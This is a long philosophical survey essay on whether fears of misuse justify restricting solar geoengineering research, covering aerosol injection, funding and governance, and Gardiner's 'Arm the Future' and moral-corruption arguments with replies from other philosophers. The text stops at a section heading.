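# Whether others' predicted misuse of knowledge justifies restricting risky research

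## Solar geoengineering and the argument against studying it

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a small share of sunlight away from the Earth to offset some of the warming that greenhouse gases cause. Nobody has yet done it on a scale that could change the climate. Most of the research so far is computer modelling, and people have long disputed whether it should continue. Some opponents point to physical side effects, while others predict that politicians, firms or states will misuse the findings. Supporters of research answer that stopping it for the second reason would keep everyone ignorant because of a guess about how people will act.

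### How the cooling would work

The most discussed method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release fine reflective particles, or a gas that turns into them, in the stratosphere. The usual candidate is sulfur dioxide, which reacts there to form sulfuric acid. The acid condenses into tiny droplets that scatter some of the incoming sunlight back to space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it released between 10 and 18 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, and by mid-1992 the average global temperature had dropped by 0.3 to 0.5°C. In *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing for policymakers, Britain's Royal Society estimates that 1°C of cooling would require 8 to 16 million tonnes a year, roughly the amount Pinatubo released, for as long as the cooling was to be maintained.

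The philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin and the climate scientist Daniele Visioni note in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* that, beyond the volcanic record, nearly all the evidence comes from climate models. The method consistently lowers the global average temperature in these models, but its effects on rainfall in particular regions vary a good deal from model to model. The effects would also depend heavily on who did the spraying and where. In the models, injecting only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, can greatly change tropical rainfall.

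The particles cool the planet without removing carbon dioxide, which continues to dissolve into seawater and make the water more acidic. This threatens organisms that build shells. A planet cooled this way would also get less rain on average than one at the same temperature with fewer greenhouse gases.

The method's most striking feature is its low cost. The Royal Society estimates a few tens of billions of US dollars a year per degree of cooling, including development, but warns that such figures are open to challenge. *Toward a Responsible Solar Geoengineering Research Program*, an earlier essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* that favoured research, gave a lower figure of a few billion a year for a project that would halve the economic damage from climate change. By comparison, investment in clean energy passed $2 trillion in 2025, according to SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?*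 (2026). The geoengineering estimates cover the direct cost of putting material in the sky and exclude any harm a badly run programme might do.

Solar geoengineering could also be hard to stop. Sulfate droplets stay in the stratosphere for a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries or longer, so anyone who started spraying might have to continue for many decades. If the spraying stopped abruptly, the particles would settle out and the warming they had masked would return, at least half of it within ten years. Researchers call this termination shock. If the particles had been masking 1°C of warming, the world would warm by half a degree or more in a decade, too fast for many ecosystems to adapt. The Royal Society estimates that even if they had been masking only 0.4°C, a sudden stop would cause faster warming than that of recent decades. A pause of a few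 months would not have this effect, and a slow wind-down could avoid it. The size of the shock depends on how much warming the particles have masked, and therefore depends heavily on whether people keep cutting emissions during the spraying.

### Crutzen's article and what followed

Scientists advising the US president raised a version of solar geoengineering in 1965, and the US National Academy of Sciences devoted a section of a 1992 report to geoengineering. But the idea stayed at the edge of climate research until Paul Crutzen, who had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on ozone, wrote an essay about it.

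Crutzen (2006), in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, pointed out that cleaning the air adds to global warming. Pollution particles kill more than 500,000 people a year, by the figure he used, but the sulfate among them also cools the planet. Sulfur lasts far longer in the stratosphere than near the ground, and he calculated that a few per cent of the amount then coming out of chimneys could replace the lost cooling for $25–50 billion a year. He thought cutting greenhouse gas emissions was by far the better course, but he judged the attempts so far "grossly unsuccessful" and said the hope that cuts would make his scheme unnecessary looked like "a pious wish". He concluded that research "should not be tabooed" and should begin with models, followed by small tests in the atmosphere, depending on the results. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has since reconstructed this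 reasoning to criticise it.

Crutzen added that the possibility of injection should not be used to justify inadequate climate policies, so the worry about misuse was already present in the essay that reopened the subject. He also counted it as an advantage that the injections could stop at short notice and let the atmosphere return to its prior state within a few years. That argument now looks weaker, because if greenhouse gases have kept rising during the injections, the quick return would cause the rapid warming known as termination shock.

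It is debatable how much Crutzen's essay itself changed. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, a set of reflections for the essay's twentieth anniversary, the climate modeller Ben Kravitz remembers that in 2007 he could read every paper published on geoengineering in a couple of days. His colleague Govindasamy Bala credits Crutzen with the many papers that followed. But American and British research bodies and the US Defense Department were already organising workshops and reports in 2003 and 2004, and the political scientist Ina Möller suspects that these mattered at least as much.

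Most of the money came later. SRM360, a website about solar geoengineering, counts $267 million in funding through 2025. Of that, $214 million arrived in 2021–2025, compared with $19 million in 2011–2015, and funders have publicly committed another $154 million from 2026 onwards. Through 2025, philanthropies supplied 38% of the money, governments 33% and private investors 29%, with almost all of the private investment going to one company. More than 99% of the total came from the richer countries of the Global North. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026) gives a lower total of $128 million for 2020–2025, but the Foundation could put a sum on fewer than half of the payments it found and thinks the real amount is at least three to four times higher. Its annual count also rises, from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025.

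Almost all the government money committed for the coming years is British. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £56.8 million programme that pays for studies of governance as well as science. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), published in November, acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology. People in the field are also organising. In February 2026 the American Geophysical Union and partner groups announced a platform for governing the research (AGU, 2026). In November Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described a private gathering of researchers, advocates and funders.

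Governments have collectively decided very little about solar geoengineering. No binding treaty specifically covers it. A 1977 convention forbids only the hostile use of environmental modification, and a non-binding 2010 resolution under the biodiversity convention urges restraint. In 2019 and 2024, countries brought proposals to the UN Environment Assembly that asked only for an assessment of the science, and both failed, as Lazard (2026) recounts in *Planetary Power*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment.

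Advisers have been more definite. In December 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment and large field experiments, but supported more research, including small outdoor experiments. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former ministers from around the world, had made much the same recommendations in 2023. In the United States, by contrast, four states had banned solar geoengineering and related activities by October 2025, and legislators had proposed bans in 30 more.

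### What people would restrict, and what they fear

"Restricting research" covers several different acts. A scientist may decline to do the work. A government or foundation may refuse to pay for it. A legislature may ban outdoor experiments but still allow modelling. Researchers or journals may withhold results from publication, or share them only with people they have vetted. Research may also be allowed only under certain conditions. In Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research*, a supporter of research complains that opponents demand a binding international system before any programme starts, along with public consultations that could veto individual projects, and argues that these demands amount to a prohibition in practice.

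If enough scientists decline to do the research, or funders refuse to support it, or legislators ban it, nobody gains the knowledge. With secrecy, somebody still has it, and who that is matters a great deal. Restrictions also vary in scope. A ban on outdoor trials would leave most present research untouched, whereas the campaign for an international non-use agreement also calls for an end to public funding. O'Loughlin and Visioni distinguish two kinds of outdoor experiment. Some reduce a particular uncertainty in a climate model, for instance by releasing a little sulfate to see how the particles form. Others test feasibility, for instance by flying an aircraft to its ceiling to learn whether it could reach the right height. Feasibility tests teach people something about how to deploy solar geoengineering but do not directly improve the model.

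One feared response is that governments and voters will cut emissions less once a cheap remedy seems to be on the way. Writers on the subject call this moral hazard or mitigation deterrence. The expectation of a remedy could be enough to cause it, even without any spraying.

Other fears are that leaders might deploy the technology in a panic, or adjust it to suit their own region and disrupt the monsoon in another. Lazard and her contributors see states and companies increasingly pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage. Two studies that ARIA funded similarly found that politics, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive negotiations more than concern for the climate did, and that participants often overlooked scientific experts.

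People acting in good faith might misread the evidence. The Royal Society reproduces four simulations of temperatures in Beijing that have the same emissions and the same injection programme, starting in the mid-2030s, and differ only in the natural variability of the climate. Over the first ten years, one run looks like a recovery and another like stabilisation, while the other two show warming that continues or even rebounds. A government could wrongly conclude from its own temperature records that the programme had worked or that it had made matters worse.

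The last fear is that a rogue state or firm might copy the technology. In a 2025 letter to *The Guardian*, which O'Loughlin and Visioni quote, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann warned that even small trials risk developing a technology that "somebody else (think Musk, Trump or Putin) might use". Scholars at a workshop described in Resources' *Addressing Social Science Questions about Solar Radiation Modification* concluded that relatively few countries could deploy aerosol injection on their own in the near future. Research reported in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) found that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature, so the low price per degree may make the technology sound more widely available than it is.

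### The argument in five premises

Every one of these fears runs through somebody's later decision. The outdoor experiments themselves have released so little material, typically kilograms or less where a volcano releases millions of tonnes, that the Royal Society regards their environmental effects as negligible. Someone who opposes such an experiment for the sake of the climate therefore needs a further step, from the research to what other people will do with it. The philosopher Britta Clark calls arguments that take this step "Anticipated Future Wrongdoing" arguments. A plainer name is the predicted-misuse argument. Written out in full, it has five premises:

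1. If the research goes ahead, others will probably respond wrongly.
2. The expected harm exceeds the benefit, compared with what would happen without the research.
3. Their wrongdoing is a reason for us to hold back.
4. Holding back does not itself wrong those kept uninformed.
5. A restriction would prevent enough of the harm.

The conclusion is that whoever decides whether to do, fund, permit or publish the research should restrict it.

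Premise 1 is a prediction, and it is only as definite as the response its defender has in mind. Premise 2 adds a comparison with what would happen without the research. In that case, nobody might ever spray sulfur, or somebody might do so knowing less. Premise 5 is a separate claim because a restriction can fail even when the danger is real, for instance if the same work moves to another country.

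The two remaining premises are moral. The argument needs premise 3 because other people would do the harm, and the fact that they will act wrongly doesn't by itself show that we must not do something otherwise innocent. Premise 4 concerns the people whom a restriction would deprive of knowledge. Most of them would never misuse it, and some live in the places that a hotter climate will hurt most.

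The argument can support different restrictions, depending on what people fear others will do. Someone who fears that a rogue firm will copy the work may want to hold back only the engineering details. Someone who fears that governments will relax their emissions cuts also has to worry about modelling papers and newspaper headlines, and may want to end the funding altogether. Both rely on the same five premises, but evidence for one case may not support the other.

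## The argument for equipping future generations with geoengineering

Supporters of research also make a prediction about other people. They expect governments to go on failing to cut emissions, and they want scientists to study geoengineering so that the people who later face the consequences have a remedy. Crutzen reasoned in this way in 2006. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, set the reasoning out in nine steps so that he could examine it, and called it the Arm the Future argument. He applies it to stratospheric aerosol injection:

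1. Reducing global emissions is by far the best way to address climate change.
2. In the last fifteen years or so, there has been little progress on reducing them.
3. There is little reason to think that this will change in the near future.
4. Without very substantial progress soon, we may at some point (probably fifty years or more from now) have to choose between allowing catastrophic impacts and engaging in geoengineering.
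5. Both options are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
7. So if we have to choose, we should choose geoengineering.
8. If we do not start serious scientific research soon, we will not be in a position to choose it.
9. So we need to start the research now.

Steps 4 to 7 concern a future choice and lead to the conclusion that geoengineering would be the lesser evil if the only alternative were a climate catastrophe. Steps 8 and 9 move from there to a conclusion about the present. Someone can accept step 7 and still reject step 9, because agreeing that something would be right in an emergency does not settle whether to prepare for it today. Most of Gardiner's objections concern this move from the future to the present.

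Gardiner largely shares the pessimism of steps 2 and 3. When he wrote the paper, figures showed that global emissions had risen by almost 30% between 1990 and 2005. *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, his later reply to commentators, cites the UN Environment Programme's finding that emissions reached a new high in 2024, 2.3% above the year before. Of the six largest emitters, only the European Union reduced its emissions that year. The UN agency still defends the 2015 Paris Agreement, partly because projections of future emissions have fallen since then and countries are adopting renewable energy faster. Gardiner replies that the lower projections may have other causes, and that economic growth is outweighing the gains from cleaner energy. By his own account, then, the forecast behind the case for research has held up rather well.

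### Why it attracts people who dislike geoengineering

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its concessions that cutting emissions would be far better and that there is something morally wrong with geoengineering. A person who dislikes the technology can therefore accept every step.

Gardiner contrasts this argument with two simpler cases for research. One is that aerosol injection is cheap, which he likens to deciding whether to have brain surgery based on the price of the knife. The other comes from Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who argued that knowledge is worth having for its own sake and that scientists could study geoengineering freely under a moratorium on testing and use. But Gardiner points out that research money is limited, so a project needs to do more than add to knowledge. Counting every blade of grass in the back gardens of Washington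 State would add to knowledge, and so would finding the cheapest way to commit genocide. The threat of a catastrophe would explain why this research should come ahead of other research, which Cicerone's case does not, and it makes the work look like help for future generations.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who generally opposed geoengineering, recalled that a version of this argument "effectively countered" the concerns of a 1992 National Academy of Sciences panel. Crutzen cited his account with approval.

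The argument also rests on a prediction of wrongdoing, namely that emitters will keep failing to do what they should. Anyone who uses it to defend research therefore can't dismiss the case for restriction merely because that case relies on a guess about how people will behave. However, Clark (2023) points out that critics of geoengineering make inconsistent predictions about the same politicians.

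Gardiner suspects that supporters are pessimistic only where it suits them. If political inertia rules out emissions cuts, adaptation, new energy technology and compensation for victims, Gardiner asks, why would a programme of geoengineering research escape it? Gardiner also expects this inertia to hinder the creation of legitimate institutions, which countries would need to decide who may alter the climate for everybody. Christopher Freiman (2022) replies in *Picking Our Poison* that geoengineering requires less collective action than the alternatives. A few governments and foundations can pay for research without anyone else's agreement, whereas cutting global emissions requires nearly everyone's cooperation. This is a fair reply about research, but a much weaker one about deployment, because many opponents fear that a state could act without asking anybody.

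### Whether this is the emergency to plan for

Almost any preparation looks sensible if we imagine a situation where it would be the better of two bad options. Gardiner therefore asks how likely the situation in step 4 is, whether there would be only two options, and whether geoengineering would be the better one, all things considered.

Even people who accept the general idea have had trouble saying what the emergency would be. *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument* (Svoboda, 2015) defended the use of solar geoengineering in a "climate emergency". *The Ethics of Climate Engineering* (Svoboda, 2017) dropped the phrase after reviewing the criticisms of it. It is hard to distinguish an emergency from a merely bad outcome, or to detect one early enough to act. Averting the collapse of an ice sheet might take cooling so aggressive that it did serious harm itself.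 A modest rise in sea level can be an emergency for a small island state and only a nuisance for a country with high ground. Leaders can also declare emergencies for their own ends. The book instead uses the term "pessimistic scenario" for any situation in which every available policy has serious moral problems. Such a scenario is much more likely than a sudden catastrophe, but it lacks the stark choice that made step 6 look obvious, so geoengineering has to be compared with the other policies much more carefully.

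The nine steps also treat the chance of the emergency as fixed, whatever researchers do. Gardiner sees no justification for this. If the prospect of a remedy weakens the will to cut emissions, research helps bring about the emergency it is meant to prepare for. It could also weaken the will to adapt, which would make any catastrophe worse. He adds that big projects, once started, tend to get finished.

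Of Gardiner's objections, this one is the most likely to show that research is wrong rather than insufficient. It is a version of the predicted-misuse argument in which the wrongdoers are governments that relax. It is also an empirical claim, which Gardiner presents as a common worry without measuring the effect. Freiman notes that the effect could be the opposite. A country that expects to suffer badly from climate change might decide to geoengineer alone, and countries in less danger might then cut their emissions to remove its reason. He thinks it is too early to say which effect is more likely.

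A supporter could admit that research raises the chance of use but argue that the risk is worth taking. Gardiner finds this version more promising than the original, but he rejects it because the present generation has better options that are not evils. He also cites the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that fifty years of technical change could make today's preparations worthless. That warning is now somewhat less persuasive, because the choice about whether to use geoengineering may come sooner. According to UN figures Gardiner now cites, there is a 21–33% chance on the current path that warming will exceed 2°C by 2050, so some of the scientists now doing the research could live to see that choice.

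### What else could be left to future people

Crutzen's emergency has not happened yet, so there is still time to act in advance. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out before asking how it got there, but someone who foresees the drowning can build a wall around the pond. Gardiner suggests, for example, that governments could fund a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to produce very cheap clean energy by 2030. In case the emergency came anyway, they could also prepare a "Strategic Solar Panel Reserve" for rapid installation, or an international programme to assist and resettle refugees. The meteorologist Lennart Bengtsson, replying to Crutzen, thought that solving the world's energy problem was more feasible than managing large-scale geoengineering.

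The world has since invested heavily in clean energy, but emissions still rose to a record in 2024. They might well have risen further without the investment, but it hasn't removed the danger. A reserve of solar panels would slow the build-up of carbon dioxide without cooling a planet that was already too hot, and a refugee programme would help people only after they had lost their homes. Svoboda notes more generally that cutting emissions cannot undo the warming that past emissions have already committed us to. Aerosol injection might reduce that warming quickly, so these alternatives can't fully replace it.

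Gardiner's objection is strongest against a policy of modest geoengineering research and little else. *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable* (Christopher Preston, 2011) quotes Gardiner's full paper, in which such a policy would "spend a few million dollars on research" whose risks our generation will probably not bear. Preston replies that hardly anyone recommends this. The Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering called for research only as part of a wider package, as did the organisers of a large scientific conference at Asilomar, California, in 2010. Preston is right about what advocates ask for, but a government could still fund the research because it is cheap and ignore the rest of the package because it is expensive.

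Geoengineering research can't take much money from better projects at present, since all the funding that SRM360 traced through 2025 is a tiny fraction of one year's investment in clean energy. Diverted resources would be a more serious concern if a programme were much larger or drew many climate scientists away from other work.

### Preparing for an emergency of one's own making

Steps 4, 7, 8 and 9 use the word "we", which Gardiner thinks obscures an important difference between generations. The present generation is failing to cut emissions, but the people who would have to choose between catastrophe and geoengineering will probably belong to a later one. So the argument is that the present generation should prepare others for an emergency it is causing.

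Gardiner illustrates this with another version of the pond. A young parent lets her child climb in and then watches, because she doesn't want to get her shoes muddy. She knows that an elderly stranger some distance away will jump in to save the child and may have a heart attack from the effort. Nobody would think she had done her duty merely by giving the stranger a swimming lesson beforehand. (The lesson, which stands for research, is an addition to Gardiner's example.) Someone whose moral failure puts others in a terrible position owes them better alternatives, and compensation if the way out is burdensome. She owes them still more if she let it happen partly because she knew somebody else would step in.

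For climate change, Gardiner thinks the debt could include a very large compensation fund or a worldwide refugee assistance programme. The present generation might even have to attempt risky geoengineering on itself to spare its descendants the danger. The nine steps include none of these heavy obligations.

But the present generation can owe future generations more than research and still owe them research. If the parent is going to let the child fall in no matter what anyone says, it is better that the stranger can swim. The further obligations would count against research only if funding it let the present generation feel that it had done all it owed. Gardiner fears this would happen. He calls the underlying fault moral corruption, the bending of moral reasoning to serve the reasoner's own interests.

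Freiman observes that geoengineering researchers need not be to blame for the emergency they are preparing for. Someone may have campaigned hard for emissions cuts, foreseen that the campaign would fail, and turned to geoengineering as a backup. Preston adds that some researchers want a method their own generation could use, so they cannot fairly be accused of leaving the risk to their grandchildren. Gardiner partly agrees, granting that geoengineering to "buy time" might endanger present people more than future ones.

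Some people defend geoengineering research as a way to help nations hit so badly by climate change that their desperation would justify using it. In *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, Gardiner (2013) examines two versions of this defence and rejects both. He argues that, whether or not desperate nations would be justified, asking only about justification leaves out other important ethical questions.

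### The family that trains for climate chaos

Gardiner offers a parallel he calls the Survival Argument to show that the form of the reasoning is flawed. If emissions do not fall soon, catastrophic climate change may plunge the world into chaos. A family might then have to choose between starving and fighting for its survival. Both are bad, but fighting is less bad. The family will not be able to fight unless it has prepared, so it should start serious preparations now.

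Gardiner thinks it would be unwarranted for the parents to devote themselves today to buying weapons, building a fortified camp, and taking the children out of school to learn combat. He also thinks it would be "an unacceptable evasion of moral responsibility", because the family would be preparing for the chaos instead of helping to prevent it. If the Survival Argument fails for that reason, an argument for geoengineering research with the same structure may fail too.

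The example persuades mainly because the family gives up everything else. Parents who kept a month's food in the cellar, sent their children to school and voted for a carbon tax would not be evading anything. The present scale of geoengineering research looks closer to storing that food than to setting up the family's camp. The cases also differ because the family would be arming itself against its hungry neighbours, whereas aerosol injection, if it worked, would cool the planet for everyone, even if some regions fared worse than others. The Survival Argument therefore counts against preparation as a substitute for prevention, but not against research alongside serious emissions cuts.

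Gardiner uses a second analogy to challenge preparation on any scale. Suppose that torture would be right if nothing else could stop a terrorist from destroying a city with a nuclear bomb. Gardiner argues that it does not follow that we should start researching torture and training torturers in preparation. Most people would agree, and they would still object if the state spent far more on preventing terrorism. How well the analogy applies to geoengineering depends on why geoengineering might be wrong. Torture violates its victim even when it succeeds, so people who think that deliberately managing the climate is wrong in itself may see a similarity. But those who object to geoengineering because it is dangerous will probably find research into it more like research on a risky drug, which is done largely to learn about the danger.

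Gardiner gets some support from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that a decent person regards certain acts as "unthinkable" and considers it dishonourable even to treat them as options. Killing one's grandmother in cold blood to prevent some great evil might be an example. Likewise, one might think it shameful to plan for a disaster that one's own future failure will cause while one can still avoid failing. Freiman finds this unpersuasive because refusing to geoengineer may also carry grave risks, and people need to know what those risks are. That seems right when the people deciding want the knowledge in order to protect others. The charge of dishonour applies better to a large emitter that studies geoengineering so that it can put off cutting its emissions.

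### Sophie's choice and marring evils

Gardiner also worries about how the choice would affect whoever had to make it. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis tell Sophie that she may save one of her two children, but that both will die if she does not choose. She saves her son and gives up her daughter. She cannot live with the memory and eventually kills herself. Many readers think she did the right thing in a monstrous situation and was wrong to blame herself. Others think that her choice was defensible and that her persecutors were guilty of creating the situation, but that she was still right to feel the choice had stained her life.

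Gardiner calls what the second group sees a "marring evil". A person commits one when she is justified in choosing the lesser evil in a tragic situation, but the choice still warrants a serious negative moral judgement on her life as a whole. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether such evils exist.

Geoengineering might force a future generation to choose whether to harm some people to save others, because the people it harmed could be different from the people it saved. If spraying aerosols into the stratosphere spared a billion people dangerous heat but brought drought to a region that would otherwise have escaped it, whoever ordered the spraying would have caused the drought. Gardiner thinks that putting others in a position where they must make such a choice may itself be a special kind of wrong. He imagines a future generation that has to burn a large amount of fossil fuel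 to prevent an immediate humanitarian disaster, knowing that this will cause further catastrophes for a later generation.

If he is right, this is a grave charge against those who keep emitting, since they create the situation, but it is less clearly an objection to research. Without the research, future people might face the catastrophe with no such decision to make, and so with nothing on their consciences. But sparing them the decision would be like sparing Sophie hers by letting both children die. Marring evils would give us a reason not to do the research only if it also made the tragic situation more likely.

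Preston instead replies that our failure to cut emissions, despite knowing where it would lead, has already done the moral damage, and that geoengineering could be a serious attempt to make amends. He adds that people who have done wrong have no licence to do more of it, so his reply depends heavily on motive. It applies to a government that sprays to protect people while its emissions fall, but not to one that sprays so that it can keep burning coal.

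### Freiman and Svoboda on choosing the lesser evil

Freiman takes Gardiner to hold that we might have a duty not to geoengineer even when the only alternative is a catastrophe and geoengineering would do less harm. Freiman argues instead that if we really do have to choose between catastrophic environmental harm and less harmful geoengineering, we ought to geoengineer. He accepts that even cautious geoengineering might cause unforeseen harm in the long run, but so might climate change, so this possibility can't rule out only one of the two. To address the harm geoengineering would do to some people, he uses a case from the philosopher Eric Mack, in which someone who will otherwise freeze to death may break into an empty cabin but must compensate the owner afterwards. Similarly, those who gained from geoengineering might have to compensate those it harmed.

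The conditional supports step 7 of the Arm the Future argument and assumes step 6. It leaves open whether the emergency will arise and whether preparing for it makes it more likely.

Svoboda considers Gardiner's suggestion that some climate futures could be genuine moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. Geoengineering could then be the best option and still be impermissible. The first difficulty Svoboda raises is that this conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can". If people have a duty to avoid wrongdoing, it must be possible for them to avoid it, and in a genuine dilemma it isn't.

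One might allow an exception for people who create their own dilemmas. A man who promises to watch a film with George and to go for a walk with Terrence at the same hour will wrong one of them through his own fault. Perhaps humanity is doing the same by failing to cut its emissions. Svoboda replies that the people facing the climate dilemma would mostly not be the ones who created it. They might be a later generation, or the citizens of a sinking island state that had emitted very little. Even a mixed group would include many who had done nothing wrong, and it seems unfair to call the group's joint action wrong because of what some members did earlier.

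His other difficulty is that a moral theory forbidding every option is of little practical use to the people who most need guidance. A government that must pick one would have no moral basis for choosing, even when some options would cause far more suffering than others.

Svoboda thinks Gardiner's unease is partly right. He describes a "Satisfied Climate Engineer" who deploys solar geoengineering because it is the best option and thinks no more about it. Svoboda thinks we can explain what is wrong with this person without holding that the deployment is impermissible. He uses Williams's idea of agent-regret, the regret people feel about their own part in an event even when they were not to blame. A careful driver who kills a child that ran into the road should feel something that a bystander need not. Likewise, people who deploy solar geoengineering should regret the harm they cause and the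 past failures that left them no better choice, while still believing that they ought to deploy it.

This answers the claim that deployment would be forbidden, but Gardiner may not hold that claim firmly. He says that an act can be a lesser evil and still be unthinkable, in which case being the lesser evil isn't enough to justify it. Yet his definition of a marring evil applies to someone whose choice is justified. On that definition, Sophie acted permissibly, but her life is still marred. That is a harsher judgment than saying she should regret her choice, but it doesn't forbid the choice. A future government could accept either judgment and still deploy geoengineering. People deciding about research today face a different question. They can agree that such a government should spray, and regret it, but still refuse to do work that they believe would make its predicament more likely.

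## Moral corruption and self-serving reasoning about geoengineering

Gardiner's fear that research would let the present generation feel it had met its obligations comes from his wider theory of why people reason badly about climate change. Gardiner (2006) first stated the theory in full in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, and he developed it in a 2011 book with the same main title. The title alludes to the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat lost where three storms met, because Gardiner argues that climate change combines three obstacles to behaving well.

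### The perfect moral storm

The global obstacle is a tragedy of the commons. Every country would prefer that all countries restrict their pollution rather than that none do, but each does better by not restricting its own, whatever the others do. Countries sometimes solve such problems because they also deal with one another on trade and security and can agree on penalties for cheating. This is harder with climate change because rich countries have produced most of the emissions, while the countries most exposed to the damage are poor and badly placed to hold them to account.

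The obstacle between generations is worse. Suppose governments look after the people now alive. Those people get cheap energy from fossil fuels, and much of the harm comes after they die. Gardiner isolates the problem by imagining generations that never overlap. Almost every generation would rather all generations restricted pollution than all overpolluted, yet each does better by overpolluting when its turn comes. The first generation lacks even this preference, because no earlier generation's pollution harms it. Later generations can't reward it for restraint or punish it for excess, so the usual remedies for a commons problem are unavailable. Each delay also makes the problem worse, for instance by allowing more investment in fossil-fuel plants that later generations will have to replace.

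The remaining obstacle is theoretical, because moral philosophers lack good accounts of how to act under scientific uncertainty, what people owe to future generations, and how to value animals and the rest of nature. Bad arguments on these subjects are therefore hard to expose. Together, the obstacles give affluent people a motive to pass burdens on to victims who cannot object, and excuses for doing so. Gardiner has since added a fourth storm, in which humanity passes burdens on to the rest of nature.

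He describes the analysis as a bold hypothesis that events could have refuted, and counts 25 years of weak climate policy as evidence for it. That is a little generous, because the theory also predicts limited action. A generation that is passing costs on will want "an appearance of progress", so a feeble treaty and a modestly useful one would both seem to confirm the theory. A harder test is whether rich countries will bear large costs for benefits that arrive after their present voters have died. They have done little of that so far, but this may be because global diplomacy tends to fail at problems this difficult, as the philosophers Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz suggested in commenting on his work.

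### What moral corruption is

The 2011 book, quoted in *Climate Change and Moral Corruption* (Di Paola, 2013), draws on Kant to define moral corruption as a tendency to rationalise that casts doubt on whether moral claims are valid or strict. On this definition, the tendency perverts the status and substance of those claims to make them fit our wishes better, and so destroys whatever made us respect them.

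Gardiner's model case of moral corruption comes from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood promises his dying father that he will look after his stepmother and half-sisters, and he means to give the sisters a thousand pounds each. His wife Fanny objects that the sisters are related to him only by half-blood and that he would be robbing their little boy. By the end of the conversation, John has decided that help with moving house and occasional presents of fish and game will be enough, and that doing more might even be improper. Fanny succeeds because fathers do have duties to their sons. Gardiner argues in *Jane Austen vs Climate Economics* that the most sophisticated forms of moral corruption work through values that people ought to respect.

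An example can distinguish moral corruption from other faults. Suppose a minister cancels a plan to close coal plants soon after her government starts funding research on aerosol injection. If she thinks the aerosols would remove carbon dioxide from the air, she is ignorant. If she knows they wouldn't and doesn't care who suffers, she is selfish in the ordinary way, and if a coal company has paid her, she has taken a bribe. If the prospect of a remedy just makes delay look less harmful to her, that is moral hazard. It needn't involve bad reasoning, since an insured driver who takes less care may have judged his own interests correctly. She is morally corrupt in Gardiner's sense if she does care what she owes her grandchildren but, to justify the delay to herself, has accepted an argument that the research meets that obligation, which she would have seen through had it been less convenient.

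Gardiner lists eight ways moral corruption can happen, including distraction, complacency and hypocrisy, and focuses on selective attention. A politician may talk at length about scientific uncertainty and never mention what scientists agree on. Theorists can be selective too. Gardiner suspects that the commons model is popular partly because it assumes that governments represent future citizens as well as present ones, which hides the conflict between generations.

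Di Paola objects that nobody can identify an evasion of duty without first knowing what the duty is. John Dashwood made a promise, whereas individuals have promised future generations nothing, and on Gardiner's own account the theory of such duties is unsettled. Di Paola adds that governments answer first to their living citizens, so a short horizon may be partly justified. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, replies that almost every state promised in the UN climate convention to protect present and future generations. He also thinks that people can recognise a clear wrong without a complete theory. That seems enough for gross cases, such as severely harming later people for a modest benefit now. It helps much less in deciding how much to spend on aerosol research, since people who agree about the duty may still disagree about how to fulfil it.

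### From moral corruption to a case against research

Gardiner doesn't set out an argument against research in numbered premises, but his work supplies the material for one:

1. Affluent people now alive gain by passing the costs of their emissions on to later and poorer people.
2. Many of them would be ashamed to do this openly, so they welcome arguments that excuse it and examine those arguments too little.
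3. The claim that we should study geoengineering for the sake of the future is an argument of this kind. The research is cheap, it sounds generous, and it leaves present habits alone.
4. The claim's appeal to us is therefore poor evidence that it is right, and a sign that people will use it as an excuse.
5. So we should hold back from the research.

Step 4 makes two claims. The first is a prediction that governments and voters will use the research to put off cutting emissions. This gives the first premise of the predicted-misuse argument a mechanism by explaining why even well-meaning people would respond wrongly. The second is that we should distrust our own belief that the research is worth doing, whether or not anybody misbehaves later. This bears on the second premise, the comparison of harm and benefit, because the people making the comparison have a stake in the answer. Evidence against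 one claim need not weaken the other. If surveys showed that news of geoengineering made voters keener to cut emissions, the prediction would be less plausible, but the people who want the research might still be fooling themselves about its value.

Gardiner's conclusion is weaker than step 5. He thinks geoengineering could be justified in some circumstances and that those circumstances might arise. He is also not accusing scientists of corruption. Preston had complained that talk of corruption makes well-meaning researchers defensive, and argued that we should trust them when they say they also want emissions cuts. Gardiner answers that he is concerned first with public discussion, and then with the governments and publics who will decide. In a setting so prone to corruption, the researchers' good intentions may make little difference. In his experience, many scientists already hesitate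 to join the field because they fear others will use their work to worsen injustice.

Gardiner also doubts that official endorsements of emissions cuts reveal much about commitment. Daniel Sarewitz, who sat on a geoengineering panel at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, later wrote that he and fellow members had conceded some points to win others. Gardiner, who withdrew from the panel's report, thinks some signatories may call for the full package of climate policies while expecting governments to adopt only the cheap part. Most committees bargain like this, so Sarewitz's account doesn't show that anyone was insincere about emissions, but it does weaken Preston's appeal to what the leading reports recommend.

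### Hamilton on the reasons for research

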